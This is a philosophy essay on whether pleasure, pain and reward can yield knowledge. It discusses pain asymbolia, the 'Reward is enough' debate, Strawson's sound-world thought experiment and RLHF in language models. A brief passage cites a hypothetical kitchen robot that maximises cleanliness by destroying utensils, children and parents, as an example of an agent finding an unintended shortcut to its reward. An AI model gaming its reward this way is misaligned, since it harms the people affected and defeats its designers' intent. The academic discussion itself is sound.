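In a review published in 2015, Waleed Brinjikji and colleagues combined 33 studies of spinal scans, covering 3,110 people who had no back pain. Many of the scans looked abnormal, and the proportion rose with age:

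| Finding in people without pain | At age 20 | At age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 43% |
| Annular fissure (a tear in a disc's outer ring) | 19% | 29% |

A person who feels no pain therefore can't conclude that her spine would look normal on a scan. But an abnormal scan wouldn't clearly show that her body had failed to register any *harm*. Nearly every 80-year-old has worn discs, so the wear may be ordinary ageing that doesn't stop the back from working. On Cutter and Tye's definition, it might not be bad for her, and then the absence of pain would be accurate. The review also included only people without pain, so it can't show how often people with back pain have damaged backs.

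Casser's *The Function of Pain* collects cases in which people were clearly harmed. When Ronald Melzack and colleagues interviewed patients at an emergency clinic in Montreal, 51 of them, or 37%, said they had felt no pain when they were injured. One foreman whose foot had just been cut off said his holiday was ruined. During the Second World War, only about a third of the badly wounded soldiers who reached a field hospital at Anzio in Italy asked for morphine.

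For someone deciding what to believe when she is in pain, pain without injury matters more than injury without pain. Casser reports that in most cases of lower back pain, doctors find no damage that could explain it, even after extensive examination. They may be missing some damage, but no one has shown that inferring an injury from an aching back is reliable. A cook who feels a sudden pain as she grips a pan, and believes that it is burning her hand, is in a much better position. Pain is therefore too broad a category to have a single degree of reliability as a sign of injury.

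Casser draws a stronger conclusion, that pain's function is not to inform an animal about damage. The spinal cord and brain can weaken or strengthen the signals from an injury, and may suppress pain while an animal escapes and increase it while the animal recovers. Casser accepts that pain is useful. Miss C., a woman who never felt pain, damaged her joints so badly by standing and sleeping in harmful positions that she died at 29. But pain could have saved her by making her move, whether or not it informed her of anything.

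The suppression of pain is not a serious problem for evaluativists, because pain may still represent harm accurately when it occurs, even if it is sometimes absent after an injury. The strengthening of pain is harder for them to explain, because the pain gets worse when the injury doesn't. Carruthers's version fits these facts best. A wounded leg matters less to an animal running for its life than to one safe in its den, so the strength of the pain may correspond to how much the leg matters at the time. But then the animal can't tell from the strength of the pain how badly its leg is hurt.

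Campos and De Luca-Noronha (2026), in *Disclaiming Anti-Representationalism about Pain*, defend the more cautious view that a pain represents only that something is threatening the body, and that it is often wrong about the place or kind of threat. For example, a heart attack can cause pain in the jaw. Some headaches that once seemed to have no cause turn out to come from inflamed tissue outside the skull. Campos and De Luca-Noronha also count faults in the nervous system's control of pain as threats that a pain can represent.

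This makes many more pains accurate, but only because each one represents something less specific. If a pain may be due to an injury, an inflammation somewhere else or a fault in the system that produces pain, the sufferer learns little more than that something is wrong with her. Counting the last possibility is especially generous to the theory, since few people would say that a faulty smoke alarm was right because it signalled its own fault.

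### Sensing without minding, and minding without sensing

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare result of brain damage, say that they feel pain but do not mind it. Bain describes how such a patient may laugh when someone sticks a pin into his hand and then offer the other side of the hand. Evaluativists hold that his pain represents what the pin is doing but not that this is bad for him.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Pain* (2025) mentions philosophers who dispute this description. Some think that these patients are not really in pain, and others think that their pain is unpleasant but much less so than usual. The patients also ignore threats that they only see or hear about. Klein therefore suggests that they have stopped caring about their bodies in some basic way. Bain agrees and fits this into his own theory. If someone doesn't care about a vase, a threat to it doesn't strike her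 as bad for her, and perhaps the same is true of a hand.

If Bain is right about this, a pain can represent harm as bad only if the person feeling it already cares about her body, so the pain could not be what first made her care.

In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a stroke patient with nearly the opposite condition. He could no longer feel sensations of pain in his left hand, but when the researchers stimulated it with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. They gave him a list of words that included "warm", "cold", "touch", "burning" and "slight pain", and he said none of them applied. Barlassina and Hayward regard this as valence with no object. Carruthers replies that the man did feel that something bad was happening in a region of his body, even if the region was vague.

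The two conditions suggest that most of what a pain reveals about the body comes from its sensory part, not its unpleasantness. The man with asymbolia can say where the pin is, though he doesn't register it as a threat. The stroke patient knew that something was bad but could say almost nothing else about it. This evidence comes from only a few patients, however, and brain damage rarely removes exactly one ability.

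### From the harm to its cause

Evaluativism is most convincing for sudden pain from a fresh injury, if badness is understood as Cutter and Tye define it. A woman whose hand is burnt in the dark can then know, without inferring it from anything else, that her hand is in a bad state and roughly how bad. This gives her an answer to the Cyrenaics. But she can't tell from the pain alone whether a stove, a hot pipe or a splash of acid caused it.

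Animals do sometimes connect a bad feeling with an outer cause. Carruthers gives the example of someone who eats a chicken salad, is violently sick in the night and, after that single experience, can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. Her brain picks the most likely cause, perhaps wrongly, from the things she remembers eating recently. She knows about those things because she saw and tasted them, so the nausea alone does not identify the chicken.

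The mussel has nothing comparable to search. Evaluativists can say that when the tide is out and the mussel's flesh begins to dry, its bad feeling accurately represents its body as being in a bad way. A reliabilist who didn't require the mussel to have beliefs might even count the feeling as a simple kind of knowledge, like the reading on Armstrong's thermometer. But the same feeling would be just as accurate if the mussel were sick at high tide, so it would not show whether the trouble was in the mussel's surroundings or inside its body.

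## The view that pursuing reward produces the knowledge it requires

An agent might also gain knowledge from pleasure and pain indirectly, by learning whatever it must know to get more pleasure and less pain. A squirrel that has to eat through the winter needs to tell good nuts from bad ones and remember where it buried the good ones. A squirrel that learns about nuts will be hungry less often, even though its hunger doesn't represent nuts.

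*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea into the general hypothesis that intelligence and the abilities that go with it, including perception, knowledge and language, all serve to maximise reward.

### From reward to knowledge

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent receives observations and rewards, and acts on its environment.
2. In a rich environment, an agent can't collect much reward without certain abilities, such as telling food from poison.
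3. So any agent that collects a great deal of reward there has those abilities.
4. A powerful enough learner will come to collect a great deal of reward by trial and error.
5. So such a learner, in a rich environment, will acquire the abilities.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help and even set up a company. The paper concludes that almost any reward might lead an agent to acquire such knowledge, because the need for knowledge comes from the complexity of the environment.

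Step 3 adds very little to step 2, since every successful agent has whatever success requires. Sutton more or less accepted this in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021), where he said that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. He explained that an agent needs a model of its world to get reward, so reward drives the creation of the model.

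TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues assert it repeatedly instead of giving evidence. The complaint is fair when applied to step 3, but step 4 could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues present the hypothesis as a conjecture. They do not guarantee that an agent would learn in a reasonable time, and they admit that someone could construct environments in which it would fail. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received no reward during a game of Go and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It became extremely strong and found new opening moves.

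"Reward is enough" defines knowledge as information inside the agent, which may be stored in the numbers it uses to choose actions or to predict rewards and observations. Some of it can be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. This definition doesn't require belief, truth or justification, so the mussel's estimate that opening its shell is worth 0.54 would count as knowledge.

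Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that an agent could be full of false information and still act reasonably well, for instance because outside rules keep it from doing harm. Silver and colleagues could answer that false information usually reduces an agent's reward, so training tends to remove it. A reliabilist might then accept much of what remains as knowledge. But training would remove only the errors that lower the agent's reward.

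### What the agent receives besides reward

Unlike the mussel, the agents in this argument receive more than reward. Silver and colleagues treat reward as one special observation among many. The squirrel's brain also receives sights and smells, and AlphaZero receives the position of every piece on the board. In their hypothesis, therefore, reward alone guides learning, but it is not the agent's only input. The same was true of the program that learned Atari games from its screen.

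Even as a claim that reward is the only teacher, the view is looser than its name suggests. Silver and colleagues consider the objection that a reward carries too little information for an agent to learn quickly. They reply that the agent can also learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan. But when a prediction fails, the next observation shows the agent what it should have predicted, which is instructive feedback. Reward still sets the goal, but much of the teaching comes from these observations. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

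### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restate the hypothesis more cautiously, arguing that a single reward may be enough if an agent pursues it very effectively. They also want agents to have rich observations, keep learning for years, and build world models.

Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards by their source. If an expert reads a cake recipe and gives it a mark, the mark depends on what the expert believes about cakes. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward depends on the cake. They call the second kind *grounded*. An agent that receives only experts' marks can learn what experts approve of, including their mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason 5,000 years ago from human answers and so explained physical events by spirits. A grounded reward could correct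 the agent, provided that believing in spirits led to worse results.

One of their examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Its success is good evidence for step 4, but its initial knowledge came from the human proofs, not from reward.

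In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that such an agent's life is a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that its knowledge is about that stream. In his view, the agent knows what will happen if it acts in a certain way and which events follow which, and it can test this knowledge by seeing what happens next.

This makes the knowledge easy to check but limits what it can be about. A squirrel might know that if it digs beside a certain tree, it will taste a nut. Berkeley could accept that claim, since a prediction about tastes does not refer to a nut that exists while nobody is digging for it.

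In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that AI still lacks agents that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. He said that programs that play Go can plan because people already know what each move does. MuZero does plan with a model it has learned, but Javed limited the claim to models built from concepts that an agent discovers for itself. So by Sutton's account, nobody has yet built the kind of agent that would best confirm the hypothesis.

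### Haas on the evaluative mind

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) makes a related claim about existing minds, arguing that they constantly rate things as better or worse and use these ratings to select what to perceive, remember and do.

Some of her evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see the two alternately. If one picture has been paired with a reward, they tend to see it first or for longer, and if one has been paired with a punishment, they tend to see the other. She also discusses remembering to do something later. People are better at this when they can earn money for it, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, are worse at it.

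Haas concludes that minds evaluate facts as well as represent them. She does not claim that evaluation guides every selection the mind makes, because a single exception would refute this and an evolved mind probably contains some. She also does not claim that evaluation comes before perception and thought, so that people have their beliefs and memories because of what they value. She thinks nobody could test that second claim, since a determined theorist can describe any behaviour as maximising reward. She distinguishes her view from that of Silver and colleagues, who hold that the pursuit of reward produces an agent's other abilities.

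Her caution fits the evidence from binocular rivalry. Reward affects which picture a person sees, but both pictures come in through the eyes. The experiments show that evaluation influences perception, but they give no reason to think it could replace perception.

### Whether reward can only select

Reward can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has produced it. Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* illustrates this, though not as an objection, with an agent that has to answer sums such as 2 + 1. At first the agent types nonsense and receives −1 each time. It takes millions of turns to type a right answer by chance.

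Glukhov argues that reward can improve what an agent already does but can't make it invent anything. Many sense organs guard against errors by sending the same signal through several cells. He grants that trial and error could settle how many cells are worth having. Engineers use a cleverer method, in which each block of data carries a short summary that helps to repair it. He holds that no agent could arrive at this method by maximising a reward.

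Sutton accepts part of the objection. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says ordinary training gradually uses up the random variety a network starts with. He proposes continually adding new units with random settings and letting training test them. Something other than evaluation therefore has to produce the units that training tests.

Feedback can be the source of an agent's knowledge even if it only selects among candidates, because random candidates contain no information about the world. Suppose that a thief opens a four-digit lock by trying combinations at random. Only the opening of the lock shows her which combination is right, and afterwards she knows it.

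The main difficulty is how long selection takes. A thief who learns only whether a four-digit lock has opened may have to try all 10,000 combinations, and each extra digit would multiply that number by ten. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, the thief would need at most forty tries. To learn something complicated, an agent needs similar help, such as rewards for partial success or examples to start from.

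Glukhov's claim about invention has held up less well. AlphaZero changed how people play Go and chess, and Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

### Whether the knowledge stays tied to one goal

Glukhov also argues that an agent's task and surroundings determine which information is relevant and even how true it needs to be. If so, an agent that pursues one reward acquires knowledge only for that task.

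Glukhov's best example casts doubt on step 2. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. They suppose that to succeed it must understand utensils, remember where they are and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy the utensils, the children and their parents. A robot that throws out every plate needs to know very little about plates. An agent may find an easier way to get its reward than its designer intended, and that way may require less knowledge.

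Silver and colleagues could answer that in a world like ours an agent has to achieve many smaller goals to do well at a large one, and that knowledge gained for one goal often helps with others. The pebble collector's knowledge of tides might also be useful for sailing. Whether it is depends on what exactly the agent has learned. If it has only learned how many pebbles to expect from each beach at each hour, a sailor could do little with that. If it has learned when the water rises, a sailor could use it. (Some theorems on world models give conditions under which a capable agent must have learned something of the second kind.)

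An agent can also learn the wrong behavior from a single reward. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post with nearly the same title as Glukhov's paper, describes a young songbird whose reward rises with the quality of its song. The bird also has to divide its time between singing and finding food, and the same reward could teach it to sing when it should eat. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that agents need several separate rewards. An animal that has learned separately how much food and how much danger each place holds can use both facts when it becomes hungrier. If it has stored only a single total for each place, it can't work out how much of that was danger.

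### Alexander's challenge

Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough for each of several abilities, including knowledge, perception and language. Alexander asks about an ability they leave out, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine as intelligent as people should be able to do it too.

To teach an agent directly to design other agents, someone would have to reward good designs, which requires a way to measure how good an agent is. Alexander notes that no computer can calculate the best-known measure exactly. He adds that if agents can learn chess, they should be able to learn to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design such agents, and so on without end. Checking abilities one at a time could therefore never establish the hypothesis.

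Silver and colleagues do not need the list, because steps 2 and 3 apply to any ability that the environment demands. An agent rewarded for something else might have to design other agents along the way. Alexander considers this reply and answers that nobody could be sure the agent would not find a way around that step, like the kitchen robot's shortcut. Success at earning reward guarantees that an agent has a piece of knowledge only if the agent could not have succeeded without it.

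Alexander also warns against arguing for the hypothesis from the fact that human beings pursue pleasure and know a great deal. If people really were reinforcement learning agents, with pleasure and pain as their rewards, the hypothesis would be trivially true. But this description may be an approximation, like Newton's physics, which also predicted many experiments correctly before it failed.

### Whether useful perception is accurate

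Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success is one possible reward and that it drove the emergence of natural intelligence. A similar dispute therefore arises about evolution. If our senses evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, do they show us what the world is like?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that perceptions do not show the world as it is. He compares them to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine while hiding how it works. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, supports this view with a theorem comparing two ways of using the same sensory information. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and chooses as if that state were actual. The "fitness" strategy works out only the expected payoff of each option.

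For example, an animal might have to choose between a cloudy pool and a clear one. Cloudy pools are rich in food 60% of the time, with a payoff of 10, and poisonous 40% of the time, with a payoff of 0. Clear pools always have a payoff of 7. An animal using the truth strategy takes the cloudy pool to be rich in food, since that is more likely than not, and chooses it for an average payoff of 6. An animal using the fitness strategy compares the average payoffs, 6 and 7, and chooses the clear pool without representing food or poison.

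Prakash and colleagues proved that if an animal can have *n* different perceptions, the probability that the fitness strategy does strictly better is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). With four perceptions this lower bound is a third, but with a hundred it is about 98%. In their model of evolution, the better strategy drives the other to extinction.

The result depends on how the strategies are defined. The truth strategy loses at the pools because it ignores the 40% chance of poison. An animal that represented both possibilities with their correct probabilities would also expect 6 from the cloudy pool, and would choose the clear one. It would do as well as the fitness strategy while knowing more about the pools. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is usually a mistake, but it does not show that perceiving accurately is a mistake.

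The probability in the theorem is also a proportion of all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, including payoffs that vary wildly between very similar states of the world. Real payoffs may be more orderly. And the theorem applies to one set of payoffs at a time, whereas an animal's payoffs change with its needs.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez replied that an earlier version of Hoffman's argument works only for animals that respond to a single cue. Suppose that a deer can safely cross a river if the water is low, or if it is higher but the deer is strong and rested. The deer can't judge how useful crossing would be from the sight of the water alone, because that also depends on the deer's own condition. The sight is most useful to the deer as a sign of how high the water is. Martínez's reply therefore depends on animals combining information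 from different sources, which many animals probably do.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) focused on changing goals. A person may want a stick for a fire at one moment and for self-defence the next, but the stick looks much the same to her. Berke and colleagues simulated evolution and increased the number of independent goals that a single perceptual system had to serve. As the number grew, the most successful systems became more accurate. This result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If an animal could see sticks only as good or bad fuel when cold, and only as good or bad weapons when afraid, changing goals would put less pressure on its perception to be accurate.

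Together, these results give some support to what Silver and colleagues say about rich environments. An animal with one need and few ways to meet it can manage with perceptions of better and worse. A fish that needs moderately salty water doesn't have to know whether its water is too salty or too fresh if it can only stay or leave, but it does if it can swim towards the sea or up the river. Even then, accuracy is useful only for features that affect some goal.

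It is doubtful, though, that evolution involves reward, since, as Alexander points out, natural selection does not provide rewards for behaviour and fitness is hard to express as a single number. For example, a mutation might make animals both more fertile and more sensitive to heat, so that its carriers multiply for generations and then die in the first heatwave. Animals do not receive their fitness as a signal, so evolution can explain how an animal came to have accurate senses without showing that the animal learned anything from evaluation.

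### When the reward is never an input

Many artificial networks do not receive their rewards as signals. Butlin describes a common way of training them in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. The network receives an observation and produces an action. A reward follows, and the training program uses it to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The network has already finished processing the observation by then, so the reward affects only how it processes later ones. The network never processes the reward itself.

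Butlin asks whether AI systems could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He concludes that a network trained in this way has no experience that evaluates what it has just observed, assuming that such an experience would have to arise while the network was processing the observation.

His point also matters for knowledge. Suppose a network opens a shell half the time, and after a high reward the training program raises this to 55%. If an engineer made the same adjustment by hand to a copy of the original network, the two networks would be identical, and neither would contain a record that a reward had occurred.

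I think such a network can learn from evaluation, because the same network persists through training and changes according to how its own actions turned out. Reward therefore doesn't shape it in quite the way that predators shape a population of moths by eating the pale ones, since no individual moth learns to be dark. People learn in a similar way to the network. A cyclist's balance improves as her brain adjusts its connections, and it would be strange to deny that she has learned to ride, even if she doesn't remember a single fall.

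The trained network can't use past rewards as evidence, because they are not available to it. An evidentialist would therefore have to look for support for its judgments in its present observations. A reliabilist could still credit the network with knowledge if training had made its judgments mostly true.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent. Alexander uses the word for the whole system that receives rewards and learns from them. In his example, a company trains an agent on a supercomputer and then installs the resulting network in many cameras. He says that the network in a camera is not itself a reinforcement learning agent because it can no longer accept rewards, although the agent that produced it did receive them.

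Other systems do take rewards as inputs. In algorithm distillation, researchers train a network on records of how other agents learned, including their observations, actions and rewards. The network can then connect its own recent rewards with what it did and change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Silver and Sutton count both kinds of adaptation as reinforcement learning.

The mussel is more like the second kind of system because it can remember a run of good feelings and compare it with a run of bad ones. A network of the first kind would only become more inclined to open and then less inclined, and might end up with almost the same weights it started with.

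## Whether evaluation alone could give the idea of an independent object

The mussel can know something about the tide only if one of its internal states is about the tide. A record of its good and bad feelings may be about only those feelings, even if it tracks the tide closely. Philosophers disagree about what a creature needs before its states can be about something that exists independently of it. Demanding accounts require it to grasp, in some way, that things continue to exist while it isn't perceiving them, while undemanding accounts require only that its states have the right causes and history.

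### Strawson's world of sound

In the second chapter of *Individuals* (1959), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson imagined a being with no sense but hearing, for whom sounds have no direction or distance. His student Gareth Evans later called this being Hero. Strawson asked whether Hero could have the idea of things that exist whether or not he hears them. Kant had held that this idea depends on space, and a world of pure sound tests that claim. Santarcangelo and Terrone (2015), in *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time*, stress that Strawson was not describing how people actually hear. He needed only the possibility of hearing a sound without hearing it as being anywhere, as may happen with music through headphones.

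Suppose that Hero hears a tune, then silence, then the tune again. He may have heard two parts of one performance that went on while he couldn't hear it, or two performances that sound alike. Strawson thought that Hero has the idea of independent things only if he can make sense of the difference between meeting the same thing again and meeting a similar one. To do that, he has to suppose that the performance was somewhere in the meantime. A woman who steps out of a concert can suppose that the orchestra is still playing in the hall while she stands in the street, but Hero's world has no such places.

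Strawson therefore gave him a substitute. Hero constantly hears a *master-sound*, which has its own timbre and a steady loudness but varies in pitch. Each of the other sounds is audible only near a certain pitch of the master-sound, as a radio station is audible only near a certain point on the dial. If the master-sound rises until a tune fades, then falls until the tune returns, Hero can say he has come back to the same performance. If the master-sound keeps rising and he hears the tune again, he can say he has found a second performance just like the first.

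Mandik, in *Objectivity Without Space*, thinks that Strawson's requirements are too strong. A flash of lightning can exist unseen even though nobody could see the same flash twice, so a thing can exist independently without anybody being able to encounter it again. The master-sound doesn't have to form a scale either. It could consist of the sounds of a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby, and Hero could count a tune as the same performance whenever he hears it with the baby. This shows that Hero could sort tunes into "same" and "similar" without anything like space. But he could follow the rule perfectly and still have no reason to think that the tune keeps playing when the baby stops crying.

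### Evans on what exists in between

In "Things Without the Mind" (1980), Evans made much the same complaint about Strawson's own version. He argued that the master-sound explains when Hero hears a tune, but not what it is for the tune to exist unheard. One possible answer is that the tune is still there but Hero fails to hear it, perhaps because he is asleep. Strawson had rejected that answer because Hero couldn't tell whether his hearing had failed or the sound had faded.

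Evans also argued that to say a sound exists unheard is to say that Hero would hear it if conditions were right. Something must make this true, he thought, as the structure of a glass makes it true that the glass would break if dropped. Evans held that we can describe whatever makes it true only by its position, shape, size and similar properties. To have the idea of an unheard sound, Hero would then need the idea of matter that takes up space, but his world contains no such matter.

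Strawson replied that things in a purely sensory world could consist only of sensory qualities. He imagined a being called Seer, who sees only patches of colour. A red patch that has moved out of view could go on being red, with no matter underneath. Mandik defends a similar position. A chair someone describes as Swiss doesn't stop being Swiss when she stops talking, and likewise a chair she sees as brown can stay brown when she looks away. Mandik adds that Evans seems to have given no argument that whatever lies behind a sound must be spatial.

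### A world of better and worse

In a parallel case, the subject feels nothing except better or worse. Its experience is much simpler than Hero's. Hero hears sounds that differ in pitch, timbre and loudness, and can hear the master-sound and a tune together, whereas this subject has only one level of feeling at a time, which a single number can describe.

Suppose someone glues the mussel's shell shut, so that it can't act. It feels 5 for a while, then −2, then 5 again. With a good memory, it can tell better from worse, earlier from later, and steady feelings from changing ones. It might even recognise a pattern, such as two slow rises and a sudden drop, as Hero recognises a tune. But it cannot tell whether an old pleasure has returned or a new one just like it has arrived. Nothing could serve as its master-sound either, because a constant background feeling would merge with every other feeling.

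Mandik's discussion of Hero shows how much this matters. Evans doubted that Hero could think of two things as existing at the same time. Mandik replied that if Hero has often heard a honk and a ding separately, and one day hears a sound that combines them, he can suppose that both have occurred at once. The supposition is reasonable because he can still hear each of them in the mixture. The glued mussel can't pick out the parts in this way, because a total of −2 might come from a pleasure of 5 and a pain of 7, a pleasure of 1 and a pain of 3, or a single mild pain, and all three would feel the same.

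Without the glue, the mussel can act, and it can again use the record of its movements to tell when a change in feeling didn't come from its own choice. While closed, it can also expect that opening would feel good now. This is an expectation about something it isn't feeling, and the glued mussel had no way to test such expectations. John Stuart Mill thought matter was no more than a permanent possibility of sensation, and on his view the mussel would have made a start on the idea of matter.

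It would be only a start toward the idea of an independent object. When opening its shell feels good again after a bad spell, the mussel cannot tell whether the old condition has come back or a new one has produced the same feeling. It still cannot tell a change in the water from a change in its stomach, just as Hero could not tell failing ears from a fading sound.

**A subject that can go back.** A limpet can crawl. Suppose that one has only a scale of feeling and a record of its own steps, and that it lives on a row of four spots that feel like this:

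| Spot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Spots 1 and 3 feel the same, but a step to the right leads from spot 1 to a feeling of 7 and from spot 3 to a feeling of 5, so the limpet can tell them apart by what comes next. It can also leave spot 2, return with the opposite step and find the 7 again. Its count of steps marks its place, as pitch did for Hero, and it can keep track of feelings that are available on the rock even when it isn't having them.

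Strawson's problem returns if the spots repeat. A limpet that keeps stepping right and feels 3, 7, 5, 3, 7, 5 might be going round a ring of three spots, so that it keeps meeting the same ones. It might instead be travelling along a row in which similar spots follow one another. The feelings and the steps are identical in the two cases. The limpet can do better if it can change what it finds. It could graze the 7 spot until the feeling there drops to 2, and then take three more steps to the right. If it feels 2 again, it is probably on a ring, and if it feels 7, it is probably on a row. (The algae must not grow back in the meantime.)

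So a creature with one scale of feeling can have evidence that distinguishes the same thing from a similar one, but its feelings alone do not provide that evidence. If the limpet forgot its steps and remembered only its feelings, it would be no better off than the glued mussel. The evidence also does not show that the steps are movements through space. Each effort "to the right" might instead move the limpet's digestion to the next of three stages, which feel like 3, 7 and 5. In that case, something would still persist independently of the limpet's mind, but it would be part of the limpet's body.

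Strawson's reply to Evans helps much less here than it did for Seer. A patch may go on being red when nobody sees it, but a pleasure that nobody feels is not a pleasure. Berkeley relied on this when he argued that heat is a pain and so cannot exist in a fire. The limpet therefore cannot think of the 7 itself as existing unfelt at spot 2. It has to think of something there that would make it feel 7, which means distinguishing a feeling from its cause. Hero can perhaps avoid that step by treating sounds as things in their own right, but a subject with only pleasure and pain cannot. Evans's demand for something behind the experience is therefore more convincing about feelings than about sounds. His further demand that this something must take up space is no better supported for the limpet than for Hero.

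### Burge's objection and his own test

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that Strawson, Evans and others set the standard for representing the world too high by requiring a creature to represent general truths about objects, such as that they can exist unperceived. But psychologists find perception in human infants and a great many animals, few of which could have such thoughts. According to the *Disputatio* review, *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge holds that perception is so common because a creature can perceive without representing the conditions that make perceiving possible. According to Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, a suitable causal relation to an object can take the place of knowing what makes it that object.

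The objection is strong against the view that an animal must understand objects before it can see one, but weaker against Strawson, who asked what Hero could think. A toad may see a worm without having the idea that worms exist while the toad is asleep.

For Burge, a state can carry information without being about anything. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but nobody thinks the tree perceives how old it is. His test is *perceptual constancy*, the ability to represent a feature as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. A friend walking away down a street casts a smaller and smaller image on the eye, but she doesn't seem to shrink. A white wall still looks white at dusk, when it reflects far less light than it did at noon. In each case the visual system separates the object's features from the effects of viewing conditions.

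A single feeling can't pass this test, just as the thirsty walker couldn't tell from her pleasure alone how much of it came from the water and how much from her thirst. Her pleasure also faded while the water stayed the same, which is roughly the opposite of what constancy requires.

A creature that can move might learn more from a series of feelings than from a single one. Suppose that two neighbouring spots give a limpet 8 and 4 units of pleasure when it is hungry, and 4 and 2 once it has eaten. A feeling of 4 could come from either spot, but the limpet can find out which by trying the other one. If its pleasure falls to 2, it has left the better spot, and if it rises to 8, it has left the worse one. If the limpet kept treating the first spot as better even after the pleasure there had halved, it would have separated a fact about the spot from a fact about its own appetite. This works only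 if its appetite changes slowly compared with its steps and affects the pleasure at both spots in the same proportion.

Burge would probably not call this perception. The constancies he discusses belong to the perceptual system itself, whereas the limpet has to remember and compare. The limpet would also find only that one spot is consistently twice as good as its neighbour, not whether it is wetter, flatter or greener. Still, the comparison has part of what makes constancy important, since it lets the limpet register a lasting difference outside its changing appetite without any thought about things existing unperceived.

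### Being about what a state was selected to track

A less demanding theory holds that what a state represents depends on its history. Ruth Millikan developed a version in 1984, and Fred Dretske developed another over the following years. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells fired when flies were there caught more food and left more descendants. On this theory, natural selection kept the cells' response because it carried information about flies. The response therefore has the function of carrying that information, which is why it represents a fly. If the cells fire at a small metal pellet, the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly. Tree rings don't represent age, because no process kept them for the information they carry.

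Learning, like natural selection, can make an internal state represent something. Dretske held that when an animal learns, a state that indicates some condition can gain control over a movement *because* it indicates that condition, and from then on the state represents the condition. This is the most promising account of how evaluation could lead an agent to represent the world, since reward and punishment keep some internal states and remove others.

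In the mussel, the state might be a nerve signal that grows stronger after several good openings and weaker after several bad ones. Tides last for hours, so the signal is usually strong when the water is in. Learning retains it because it makes the mussel open at the right times. On a selection theory, the signal could then represent that the tide is in, and it would be mistaken if a lucky splash of food kept it strong at low water. The mussel would not need to think about the sea or compare the same tide with a similar one. (Whether so little input could support accurate guesses about a hidden state is a separate question, which Bayesian probability can make exact.)

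It is unclear, however, what the signal would represent. Philosophers have long argued over whether the frog's cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things, since these usually came together. The mussel's signal might instead represent coming pleasure. If an experimenter rewarded the mussel for opening at low tide by stimulating its nerves directly, the signal would grow strong on dry rock. This would be an error if the signal represented the tide, but not if it represented coming pleasure, because the pleasure would arrive. The mussel retained the signal through learning because it predicted pleasure, which favours the view that it represents pleasure. Someone who thinks it represents the tide can reply that natural selection had already linked the mussel's pleasure to food. That reply isn't available for a newly designed machine, whose reward has no such history.

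### Human feedback and language models

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; journal version 2026), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They ask whether anything inside such a model is about dogs or rainstorms, or whether only its human readers connect its words with the world. The model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it may have learned only from text.

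They set two conditions. First, a state of the model must carry information about the thing in question, though the chain of causes can be long. People who had seen rain wrote about it, so text carries information about rain. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Second, training must have kept the state because it carries that information.

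The second condition is harder to meet. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its success depends on what the text says, not on what the world is like. Developers later use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers by standards that typically include truthfulness. Another program learns to predict the rankings, and its scores become the model's rewards. The reward for an answer about a mountain's height now depends partly on the mountain's actual height. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that states that help the model give true answers acquire the function of tracking the world, so that a false answer is a misrepresentation. *Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that this kind of training can make truth part of the standard for a model's internal states and so turn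 some of them into beliefs.

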